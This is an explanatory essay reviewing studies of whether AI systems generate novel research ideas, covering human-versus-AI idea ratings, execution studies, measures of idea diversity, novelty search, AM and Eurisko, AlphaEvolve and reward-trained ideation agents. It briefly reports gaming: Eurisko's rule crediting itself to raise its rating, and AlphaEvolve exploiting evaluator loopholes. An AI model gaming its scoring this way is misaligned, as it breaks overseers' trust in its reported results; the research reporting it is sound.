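*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from AI with ideas from people, using more than 100 researchers in language technology as writers and raters. Forty-nine each wrote one idea, and an AI agent produced ideas on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers, some of whom had also written ideas, then rated the proposals without knowing where they came from. All the ideas had to be about prompting, which means finding better ways to word and arrange the instructions for a language model. Researchers can test such ideas within a few months without expensive equipment.

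The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. It searched for relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, threw out near-duplicates and ranked the rest by comparing them in pairs. The people and the agent followed the same instructions and filled in the same template. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style so that the prose wouldn't reveal whether a person or the agent had written it. This seems to have worked, because in a small trial experts who tried to pick out the AI ideas were right only half the time.

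On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference remained when Si and colleagues averaged the ratings for each idea or each reviewer. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, 5.19 against 4.55, though this result was less robust. They scored slightly lower for feasibility and slightly higher for overall quality, but both differences were small enough to be due to chance.

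However, the AI had beaten good researchers' fairly ordinary ideas, not their best ones. Most of the experts thought up their idea on the spot, and they had only ten days. On average, they ranked it in the top 43 per cent of the ideas they had worked on.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split them into two groups, used one group's ratings to pick the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group agreed. It did 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and 66 per cent in the same test on finished papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Averaging hundreds of ratings can still reveal a real difference between two groups of ideas, even though one reviewer's rating of one idea is very weak evidence.

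"Novel" also had a narrow meaning in this study. A prompting idea can show some of the five kinds of novelty, such as a new method or a known method applied to a new problem, but the rules didn't allow for a new framework or a question as broad as Carnot's.

### What happened when researchers tried the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas from the first study worked. They recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, one each. The researchers chose their topics but received an idea at random, without being told whether AI or a person had written it. Each spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. Another 58 experts then wrote 181 reviews of the results, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

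| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on each of the four measures, and their advantage disappeared. These drops were significantly larger than those for the human ideas, which mostly kept their scores.

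Afterwards the human ideas had higher average scores, but with only 43 ideas the difference could be due to chance. It is statistically significant on some measures only if each of the 181 reviews counts as independent evidence, and they aren't independent, because four or five reviews describe the same project. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

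Part of the fall may be regression to the mean. If ratings are noisy, ideas that score unusually high will tend to score lower the next time, even if the ideas haven't changed. The AI ideas in this experiment started at 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the average AI idea in the first study scored about 5.5. But this effect can explain only about half a point of the 1.9-point fall.

Changes to the projects explain little more of the drop in the AI ideas' scores. The rules allowed the researchers to adjust the experiments but not the proposed method. Six of the AI proposals called for recruiting people to evaluate the results, which would have taken too much time and money, so the researchers used automatic evaluation instead. A reviewer in the first study had been excited by one of these ideas because native speakers would judge the output. After the change, a reviewer complained that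 nobody could tell whether the output had improved. Yet when Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of the remaining AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

Si and colleagues think the main reason is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting it would then be, whereas reviewers of a finished project could see whether it had worked. One AI idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed problems that proposal reviewers had rarely raised, such as heavy computing requirements or no comparison with the best existing methods.

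This doesn't fully explain why AI ideas suffered more, since people's proposals were untested too. The human writers may have had a better sense of what would work because they had run similar experiments. Language models may also be unusually good at making an untested method sound promising, and the AI proposals had more room to do so because they were about 30 per cent longer than the human ones. The AI ideas' novelty scores fell as well, even though a method that fails is no less new. A loosely described idea may look more original than the specific experiment someone eventually runs.

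### Ideas change during research

The ban on changing the method made the comparison fair, but also unlike normal research. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how eight projects in machine learning and language technology developed, using accounts by the people who did the work. They argue that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with.

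One project aimed to train a model to describe tables of data in words, using only a few hundred examples. The researchers started with an existing network that can either generate a word or copy one from the table. Their first results suggested that a few examples were enough to learn copying but far too few to learn to write fluently. They returned to the paper that had introduced the network and realised that they could replace the half that generated words with a model already trained on large amounts of text. This improved idea depended on the first results, which nobody had when the project began.

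So Si and colleagues compared first drafts of ideas. If people revise bad first drafts into good ideas, an AI draft that fails after 100 hours of work might still have led to a good one. The same is true of the human drafts, and we can't tell from the study which would have improved more.

Li and Chen also ran a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten pairs, and giving the judge access to related literature didn't prevent this. An untested idea has an unfair advantage on paper because no experiment has yet revealed its weaknesses.

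### Newer models and automatic judges

Newer models may propose better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was more than two years old by late 2026. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the agent from Si and colleagues' first study on two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2. They compared the agent with several other systems on 40 topics across the computational, physical, life and social sciences.

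The most original ideas were generally not the most feasible. With GPT-5.4, Si and colleagues' agent scored 7.2 out of 10 for originality, the highest of the five systems, but only 4.4 for feasibility. With the same model, the idea-proposing stage of another research agent, The AI Scientist, scored 4.7 for originality and 7.9 for feasibility. An agent's design therefore had a large effect on its ideas. The pattern was similar with GLM-5.2, though originality scores differed less.

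But the judges in this study were language models, and their scores only partly matched experts' views of novelty. When Yu and colleagues compared the judges' originality and novelty scores with the expert ratings from the first study, the correlations were between 0.36 and 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. The experts' own ratings had also predicted poorly how projects would turn out. In the execution study, scores from before and after the work were mostly only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas that reviewers had found more exciting in advance tended to be rated less exciting once somebody had carried them out.

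The obvious way to use AI is to generate thousands of ideas and keep the best. A system whose ideas are mediocre on average could still be extremely valuable if one in a thousand were brilliant and somebody could pick it out. In 2024 the best automatic judge that Si and colleagues tried agreed with the experts 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. If nobody can recognise a good idea on paper, researchers have to test many of them. Each test took 100 hours in the execution study, so testing would become the bottleneck again.

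### Four thousand ideas, two hundred of them different

Generating more ideas also helps less than you might expect, because most of them repeat earlier ones. The agent in the first study produced 4,000 ideas on a topic, but only about 200 were left after Si and colleagues removed any that closely resembled an earlier one. They had given the agent the titles of its previous ideas and told it not to repeat them, but each batch contained fewer new ideas until there were almost none.

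If a thousand research groups each took one idea from such a stock of 200, an average of five groups would work on each idea. The growth models account for this duplication by raising research effort to a power below 1. If the agent is typical, that power might be quite low for ideas that come from copies of one model.

The count of 200 depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same, a cut-off Si and colleagues chose after inspecting examples. Newer models may also repeat themselves less. Yu and colleagues asked each system for five ideas per topic, and judges scored how much the five differed. The scores varied widely between systems. With GPT-5.4, a single prompt scored 6.2 out of 10 and Si and colleagues' agent scored 8.0. Five ideas are too few to show whether a system runs out of new ones after 200.

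### Measuring the spread of AI ideas

Tang and Yang (2026) compared AI ideas with human papers on a much larger scale in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They divided 12 fields, from medicine to sociology, into 155 research areas, such as offshore wind power and pancreatic cancer treatment. They gave AI systems the titles and abstracts of five related papers from one area and asked for a new idea. Repeating this with different papers produced 219,655 usable ideas.

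The ideas came from five set-ups, each run on five models. One set-up was a single prompt. The other four were research agents that could search for more papers and then improved their ideas in different ways, such as criticising their own drafts or holding a tournament between rival hypotheses. All the prompts called for novelty, and one called for something "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

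To compare the ideas with papers, Tang and Yang had a language model extract the research question and method from each. Another program turned this text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like coordinates on a map. Texts with similar meanings get similar coordinates. The distance between two texts is:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between their embeddings

Tang and Yang used the distance between embeddings for two of their measures. It is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

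Exploration breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in a research area. If three ideas are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 apart, their breadth is 0.6. The AI ideas had an average breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for the same number of human papers, so the AI ideas were 7.5 per cent closer together. The difference is not large, since these values correspond to angles of about 64 and 66 degrees, but it appeared with every set-up and every model. Mixing ideas from different models raised the breadth only to 0.570, still below that of the human papers.

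Exploration distance is how far an idea lies from the average position of its five starting papers. It was 0.322 for AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five, so by this measure the human papers were further from the starting papers.

For the third measure, frontier alignment, Tang and Yang took the most common tenth of keywords in a field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared in the AI ideas. The AI ideas included 28.5 per cent of these keywords, while the later human papers included 36.5 per cent.

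One set of five starting papers was about how a program can learn from connections between distant points in a network. All five set-ups proposed another way to capture such connections. Their methods, named PolyWalker, GraphMamba, PolyWalk-LR, PolyDiff-GNN and AdaptiveWalk-GNN, mostly combined parts found in the five papers, such as polynomials and random walks through the network.

Tang and Yang also checked whether each idea contained a research question that was missing from its starting papers. In the July 2026 version of their study, only 10.5 per cent did. In an earlier version, limited to papers from three machine-learning conferences, about 15 per cent of ideas contained a new question, while 37 per cent contained a new method.

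The share of ideas with a new question was estimated at 10.5 per cent, but the exact figure is uncertain. When three language models independently checked which ideas had a new question, they all agreed on only 74 per cent of the ideas. The 26 per cent on which they disagreed is larger than the estimated share itself. A question that is new compared with five papers may also be old in the field as a whole. A low percentage is not in itself a bad sign, since people doing normal science rarely ask new questions either.

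### Does the study show that AI is narrow?

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell further short of the breadth of human papers than the other four models, which were small by the standards of 2026, with between 8 and 35 billion adjustable values. Its ideas had a breadth of 0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers, and they also stayed closest to the starting papers. But the budget allowed only 2,400 runs with GPT-5.4, about 1 per cent of the total, all starting from papers published in 2022. GPT-5.4 is also older than the models behind the autumn's mathematical results. The study therefore gives some reason to doubt that making models larger is enough to widen the search, but it doesn't rule that out.

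A more basic problem is that distance between texts isn't the same as novelty. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the five models, produced the ideas furthest from its starting papers. It is unlikely to have been the most inventive, since confused or irrelevant ideas can also be far from those papers. An important idea can also be close to earlier work, as a description of Whittle's jet engine would have shared much of its vocabulary with earlier writing on compressors and turbines.

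The results for Agent Laboratory show why breadth and distance need separate measures. This set-up used a prompt for ideas unlike anything seen before. Its ideas were nearly as far from the starting papers as human work was (0.382 against 0.410), but they were closer to one another than the ideas of any other set-up. The prompt seems to have pushed the models away from the papers, but often in much the same direction.

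The five starting papers could also have produced some of the narrowness, because an idea that blends several papers will tend to lie between them. If each paper were a random number and each idea the average of five, the ideas would vary less than half as much as the papers, however imaginative the author. Tang and Yang's starting papers were closely related, so the effect should be much weaker in their study, but the gap it would need to explain is only 7.5 per cent.

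The researchers who wrote the later papers didn't work under this restriction. They could draw on everything they had read, and needed to cite only one of the five papers. They had also finished their research, while the AI systems had only made proposals. If Li and Chen are right that experiments reshape ideas, finished papers should be further from the starting literature than proposals, even when the same person writes both. A fairer test would be to ask human researchers for proposals based on the same five papers. Si and colleagues gave people and AI the same instructions, but they collected only 49 human ideas, on seven topics.

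*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) starts with human papers and reconstructs which earlier works probably inspired each one. This should make the comparison more realistic than using an arbitrary set of five papers. The paper also finds that AI ideas cluster around certain kinds of opportunity, while human papers are more diverse. Because the two studies agree, the narrowness is less likely to be an accident of Tang and Yang's design, though both compare AI proposals with published human work.

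The frontier measure is flawed because it rewards ideas that match what most people will study next year, which a new direction rarely does. An AI that had proposed the turbojet in 1929 would have scored badly. The result shows that AI systems are poor at predicting where a field is going, not that they fail to find new directions. They predicted poorly even though their training data probably included some of the later papers, which should have helped them.

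Tang and Yang's estimate of impact is even less reliable. They gave each AI idea the average citation score of the 20 most similar human papers, and found that the AI ideas lay in areas with fewer citations. But when the method is applied to human papers, its predictions have a correlation of only about 0.16 with the papers' own citations, which means it accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation.

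Mathematics was the only one of the 12 fields where AI ideas were not more concentrated than human papers. Their breadth exceeded that of human papers by 0.008, too little to be statistically significant, and one field in 12 may differ from the rest by chance. The mathematical ideas still stayed closer than human work to their starting papers and covered less of the next year's topics. The result is therefore weak evidence of a link to AI's success in mathematics, especially the unit distance proof, which brought number theory into geometry.

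### What happens when scientists use AI

Scientists who use AI don't have to accept its ideas, so its effect on science could differ from its effect in these experiments. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu, Yong Li and James Evans used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million published papers in the natural sciences relied on AI.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But with the use of AI, the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by about 4.6 per cent, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent. AI thus seems to help individual careers while slightly narrowing science as a whole.

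Part of the career advantage probably arises because successful and well-funded groups can adopt new tools like AI sooner. The narrowing is harder to explain this way, but it is much smaller. A narrower range isn't always bad, because a field that has just found a promising method should concentrate on it for a while, as aircraft engineers did with the jet engine.

### Narrow models or plentiful data

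The *Nature* paper and Tang and Yang's experiment measure different things. The papers that the *Nature* paper studies go back decades, and many of them use machine learning to find patterns in data. Most of the AI in them is not a chatbot that suggests ideas. Machine learning of this kind works best where somebody has already collected a lot of data. AlphaFold2, for example, depended on protein structures that laboratories had already determined. A scientist who wants to use AI therefore has a good reason to choose a topic with plentiful data, even if the AI never proposes anything.

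In Tang and Yang's experiment, the researchers chose the topics, and the systems needed no data to propose an idea. The ideas still clustered within each area, in sociology and business as well as biology and physics, so a shortage of data can't be the direct cause. The cause must be the models themselves, their instructions or the restriction to five papers.

The experiment would also not detect the effect that Hao and colleagues describe, because breadth within each research area could stay the same even if every scientist moved from a topic with little data to one with a lot. Both kinds of narrowing could therefore happen at once, with AI drawing scientists towards fewer topics and then suggesting similar ideas to everyone who works on them.

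AI suggestions and the published literature may reinforce each other's focus on data-rich topics. Language models learn from published papers, and fields with plentiful data produce many of them. A model might suggest data-rich topics more often simply because its training data includes more papers on them. Researchers who follow those suggestions will add to the literature that the next model learns from.

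Still, each cause calls for a different remedy. If the cause is that models produce similar ideas, developers can change how the models search, and several groups are trying to. If the cause is that researchers go where data are plentiful, a model that proposes more original ideas won't help much by itself. Somebody has to pay for measurements on a neglected topic before there is enough data to show whether AI would be useful there. Choosing that topic means deciding which question is worth pursuing, and so far both expert ratings and automatic judges have been poor at predicting which ideas will turn out well.

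## How could a machine search for new directions?

Tang and Yang found that AI research agents tend to propose similar ideas, and adding more agents of the same kind won't make the ideas much more varied. Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to build machines that deliberately look for something new. Their methods differ mainly in what they reward.

### Why a fixed test favours refinement

Most learning programs improve by trying changes, testing them and keeping whatever scores best. Small changes to a good design are usually the safest way to raise the score. A design based on a different principle often scores worse at first because nobody has refined it yet, so a search that keeps only improvements discards it. Programmers compare this to a walker in fog who always steps uphill and ends up on the nearest hilltop, which may not be the highest.

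Rewarding the average result adds another bias. Suppose one kind of idea always adds 1 point to a score, while another has a 1 per cent chance of adding 50 points and otherwise adds nothing. The risky kind adds only half a point on average, so training that raises the average reward teaches a model to propose the safe kind. But a laboratory that tests a hundred ideas and keeps the best would get only 1 point from the safe kind, and would have a 63 per cent chance of getting 50 from the risky kind.

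The test also fixes the question, so a program scored on the horsepower of its engines gains nothing by asking a question like Carnot's.

### The Automated Mathematician

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program that explored mathematics without being given a specific problem to solve. His Automated Mathematician, or AM, started with about 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb. Some rules made new concepts by generalising, restricting or combining old ones. Others rated how interesting a concept was, and the program always worked on the task with the highest rating.

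One of AM's rules was to take an interesting operation and look at the cases where it gives an extreme result. AM applied this to listing a number's divisors, and looked at numbers with very few. Those with exactly two divisors are the primes. Those with exactly three include 4, 9 and 25, and AM found that each is the square of a prime. Another rule favored concepts with unexpected connections, so this one raised the rating of primes. AM later arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It could find patterns in examples but couldn't prove anything.

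All of this was known mathematics, and after a while AM produced little of interest. Lenat first blamed his rules, which he had written for sets and which gave poor guidance once the program moved on to numbers. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown added that AM had owed much of its success to the programming language Lisp. AM stored each concept as a short Lisp program. If you delete the part that compares items from the Lisp test for whether two lists are identical, what remains tests whether they have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* also argues that many of AM's concepts were already implicit in how the program represented mathematics.

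Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also change its own rules. It rated a rule highly if it had helped create valuable concepts, and one rule got a high rating by adding its name to the credits for concepts that other rules had created. So fixed rules for interestingness eventually stop leading to new ideas, and rules that the program can rewrite need some outside check.

### Rewarding difference

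Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a much simpler rule in 2008, which they called novelty search. The program ignores the goal and rewards whatever differs most from what it has already found:

novelty of x = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) ÷ k

Here d₁ is the distance from x to the nearest earlier find, d₂ the distance to the second nearest, and so on up to the k-th.

A robot might start at the point (0, 0) of a maze, with the goal three steps north at (0, 3). A long wall lies just north of (0, 1), and the only way round it is to the east. A robot that drives straight at the wall and stops at (0, 1) ends 2 steps from the goal. One that drives east to (4, 0) ends 5 steps away in a straight line, farther than where it started. A search that rewards closeness to the goal therefore keeps breeding robots that drive into the wall.

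Suppose earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and k is 3. Another robot that stops at (0, 1) is 1, 0 and 1 steps from these points, so its novelty is about 0.7. The robot at (4, 0) scores about 3.8. The search keeps that robot and tries variations on it, and some of those will get round the end of the wall.

In Lehman and Stanley's hardest maze, novelty search evolved a robot that reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked in only 3. They argue that there are only so many simple ways to fail, so a program that must keep doing something different eventually has to do something more complicated.

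Novelty search worked partly because the maze was small and walled in. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, it rarely succeeded, because robots could keep finding new places to stop outside the maze. Research is much more like the opened maze, since the number of untried ideas is practically unlimited and most of them are useless. The method also needs a way to measure how different two results are. For robots, this was the distance between the places where they stopped. There is no such obvious measure for ideas, and using the distance between embeddings can give confused ideas high novelty scores.

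### Rewarding progress in understanding

Since the early 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on a reward for curiosity that should not lead a program into nonsense. A program rewarded simply for surprises, meaning observations it failed to predict, will watch random static on a television forever, because it can never predict the next picture.

Schmidhuber's solution was to pay for learning instead. A program that has found a pattern in its observations can store them in fewer bits, in the same way that "a thousand zeros" is shorter than the zeros written out. In his later formulation, the reward is the number of bits saved on the same observations:

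reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

The table gives rough figures for three sequences of 1,000 binary digits.

| Sequence | Bits before | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 alternating, a pattern the program knows | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Digits from a simple rule the program has just worked out | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

The coin tosses remain unpredictable, but the program gets no reward for them because it learns nothing from them. Once it has learned the rule in the last row, it gets no more reward from that sequence either and has to look for another.

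The weakness is that the reward depends in practice on what the program can currently learn, because no program can calculate the shortest possible description of arbitrary data. The digits of pi look random to a learner that doesn't know where they come from. It would get no reward from them until it found a formula, and it might well have moved on by then. Many important scientific ideas probably also give no reward until they are found. The reward also doesn't depend on what the observations are about, so a hidden regularity in a railway timetable can save as many bits as a law of nature.

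### Programs that evolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve do have a goal, but try to keep the search varied on the way to it. In both, a language model writes the variations. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the newer system as a pairing of the company's Gemini models with automatic evaluators. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a simple starting program, some advice, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a score.
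2. The language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new versions.
4. The best ones join the population, and the loop returns to step 2.

If only the top-scoring programs survived, the search could get stuck on one that beats its close variants but isn't the best overall. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) names two techniques that prevent this. The first evolves several populations on separate "islands", so that an early success can't take over everywhere. The second, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by traits such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a long program only has to beat other long programs to survive.

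FunSearch evolved single functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from small language models. It is best known for finding a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, where the previous record was 496. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). For most of the problems, they had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for an answer rather than programs that construct one directly. Each call to the language model is slow and compute-intensive, but it produces a search method that can check millions of candidates with little computation.

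AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer to most of the 67 problems and improved on several. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that, for multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) of 54 different sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 sizes and beat it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the schoolbook method and 49 for a method Volker Strassen found in 1969. A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that critical parts of Google's infrastructure ran on algorithms the system had improved.

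These are mostly better answers by known methods. For example, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps when n is very large, and mathematicians have spent decades lowering the best known value of ω. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it from 2.371339 to 2.371177. For matrices with a million rows, that saves about 0.2 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors. The researchers' own optimisation method achieved about 60 per cent of the gain, and AlphaEvolve achieved the rest by improving that method. Dupont and colleagues note that every advance on ω in the past 40 years has used one technique, the laser method, which now seems to be yielding only small refinements, much like the piston engine in 1945.

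AlphaEvolve has occasionally led people in a new direction. Georgiev, Terence Tao and their co-authors used it to look for small Nikodym sets. A set of points in a finite grid is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built one out of complicated surfaces. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and added ideas from probability. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous record, and Tao wrote it up in a separate paper.

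In a related experiment, AlphaEvolve improved after getting a hint that nobody could give on a new problem. Working in two dimensions, on a grid with q points along each side, it at first managed to leave out only about q log q of the q² points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it eventually did so. If q is about 10,000, this is an increase from roughly 90,000 points left out to a million.

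### The evaluator does much of the work

How well AlphaEvolve searches depends on how it scores attempts. One of the 67 problems was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The search went better with a score based on the distances between cylinders than with the more obvious score, the number of cylinders that touch. The distance score improves a little with every step in the right direction, while the count can be the same for a near miss as for a hopeless attempt. The system also found loopholes in the scoring. For instance, if an evaluator checked that a function was positive only at certain points, a program could score well with a function that was negative between them.

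Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. Other experts who worked with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions, according to the study *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). The difference probably depends on how well people understand a problem beforehand. The score is often obvious in a well-known area of mathematics, but working out what to measure may be most of the research in a new direction.

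We also can't tell from a rising score what kind of progress a program has made. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage.

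The researchers also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only their numerical settings, using a standard method with 24 trials each. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared, the tuned program matched or beat the best program that evolution had found by the end of the run. So most of the late progress in those runs was probably tuning. The runs lasted only 100 steps each, and a longer search with a stronger model might find more new structures.

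Georgiev and his co-authors think their tool excels at finding things that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They write that it is "likely not the right tool to use" where progress needs "genuinely new, deep insights".

### Ideas that have to survive an experiment

In the earlier execution study, people carried out every idea. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated that step in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. A language model proposes an idea in words, a model writes the code for it, and a computer cluster runs the experiment and returns a score, so nobody has to judge whether the idea sounds good.

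They gave the system two tasks. It had to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and to improve the final stage of training for a model that solves mathematical problems. An evolutionary search ran for ten rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. At first, half the ideas were variations on earlier successes and half had to be completely different. The share of variations then grew.

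| Task | Starting method | Best found by search | Best by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time for the small model | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Accuracy in mathematics | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |

Students on a Stanford course set the human record in mathematics, and specialists in a public contest set the human record in training time. The winning idea in mathematics was to remove two parts of the standard training method and tune the settings carefully. Of the three models that generated ideas, Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 soon stopped improving.

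Si and colleagues then tried reward training on a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, with the experiments' scores as the checkable reward. On the mathematics task, the average score, counting failed experiments as zero, rose from 25 to 34 per cent over 40 rounds, but the best score in each round didn't improve. On the other task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round were versions of two simple tricks, swapping one standard component for another and averaging several saved copies of the model. By round 68, the number had risen to 119.

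The cause seems to be the bias towards safe ideas. Complicated ideas more often led to code that crashed and received no reward, so the training steered the model away from them. The model also spent less and less time reasoning before it answered. The researchers briefly tried several remedies, including a penalty for similar ideas, but stopped when they saw no clear gain in the early rounds. The evolutionary search used much stronger models, so the experiment doesn't show that reward training is worse in general.

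### Combinations that nobody is placed to find

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) looked for research directions that make sense but that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. They measured these two properties separately.

A language model first broke 16,068 papers about language models into short statements of method. A clustering program grouped these into 273 recurring ideas, which the researchers call atoms. They then trained two small models. The coherence model learned which atoms tend to appear together in a paper, so it gives a high score to a combination that resembles a real one. The availability model learned which atoms belong together in one researcher's work. A combination counts as available if it lies close to what several authors have already done, and as unavailable if hardly anyone has the right background. The final score is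 a weighted average:

score = (1 − β) × coherence + β × unavailability

Both quantities are on a common scale, and β sets how far the program moves away from what researchers already do. With β at 0.7, the program ranked all 3,353,896 possible sets of three atoms and kept the top 300. Claude Opus 4.7 then turned each set into a short proposal.

The 300 sets scored 225 on a measure that estimates how many distinct ideas a collection contains. When Claude chose the atoms itself in 300 separate requests, its choices scored only 57. When it chose all 300 sets in a single request and could see its earlier choices, they scored 198. Much of the sameness therefore came from how people had prompted the model.

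Ten people with postgraduate degrees each rated one idea per method. The alien ideas and Claude's tied at 4.03 for overall quality, and ideas made from three random atoms got 3.75. Ten ratings per method are too few to conclude much from such differences. A good language model can apparently write a plausible proposal around almost any three atoms. The random ideas did much worse after an automated system ran preliminary experiments and wrote reports. GPT-5.5 judged those reports and ranked the alien ideas highest on average, just ahead of Claude's. It agreed with individual experts 68 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 58 per cent.

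Artiles and colleagues also tested whether their scores could predict real research. They rebuilt the system from papers published before 2025 and had it pick 10,000 of the 1.14 million possible combinations. With β at 0, its picks included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, about 36 times as many as chance would give, but only 29 of the 762 were completely new. With β at 0.4, its picks included 453 of the 2,424, and 40 of those were completely new, compared with about 12 new ones expected by chance.

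This is good evidence that the coherence score is meaningful, but it is weak evidence about the alien directions, because an idea that researchers are unlikely to reach shouldn't turn up in their papers the following year. At β = 0.9, the list contained none of the 2025 combinations, which we would expect whether the ideas were useless or brilliant and far ahead of their time. Some combinations may also be rare because people tried them, failed and never published. The researchers acknowledge that the system can only recombine the atoms it has. The study comes partly from Tiptree Systems, which funded the work and develops commercial tools for discovering research ideas.

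### Teaching a model when to be unconventional

The French biologist François Jacob distinguished "day science", the orderly testing of hypotheses, from "night science", the wandering and guesswork that come before it. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do more night science. Their system receives only the title of a research project and takes up to five steps to develop a proposal. It can search for papers, simulate a debate between experts, "spark" (find an assumption and reverse it), write up its ideas, or stop. For each of the first three actions, it also picks a level of creativity from 1 to 5. A debate, for example, is with a close colleague at level 1 and with people from distant disciplines at level 5.

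During training, another language model, GPT-4.1, gave each finished proposal three marks, which counted equally:

reward = (distance from earlier work + feasibility + relevance) ÷ 3

Early in training, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen step with a random one so that the model would try options it rarely picked.

They tested the system on 491 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded. The original proposals aren't public, so GPT-5.1 reconstructed one for each project from its summary, results and papers. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reconstruction or the system's proposal was more original. The larger of the two trained models won 69 per cent of these comparisons, up from 2.5 per cent before training. When a separate model, SciJudge, predicted which proposal would earn more citations, the same trained model won 33 per cent, up from 1 per cent. Two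 people checked a sample and agreed with the automatic judges about three-quarters of the time.

Written instructions about creativity mattered more than randomness. The researchers also trained a smaller version with the same reward, but for this one a higher creativity level only made the choice of words more random. It won 20 per cent of the originality comparisons, while the version with written descriptions of each level won 56 per cent. The trained model's proposals also covered a wider range of approaches than before, whereas the model in Si and colleagues' experiment had narrowed to two tricks. This shows that reward training doesn't always destroy variety. Kargupta and colleagues rewarded distance from earlier work and trained on thousands of topics, while Si and colleagues rewarded only results on a single task.

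But the wider range came with a less reliable reward. Si and colleagues' reward was the result of an experiment, while this one was a language model's opinion of a proposal that nobody had tried. The earlier execution study showed how badly opinions of untested ideas can mislead. When the researchers also rewarded each intermediate step for exploring and contributing, originality rose by 5 points and predicted citations fell by 4. On a project about video lectures, that version suggested putting deliberate errors into lectures for students to find. The idea is distinctive, but the proposal supported it with figures that nobody could verify.

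### Importance takes years to show

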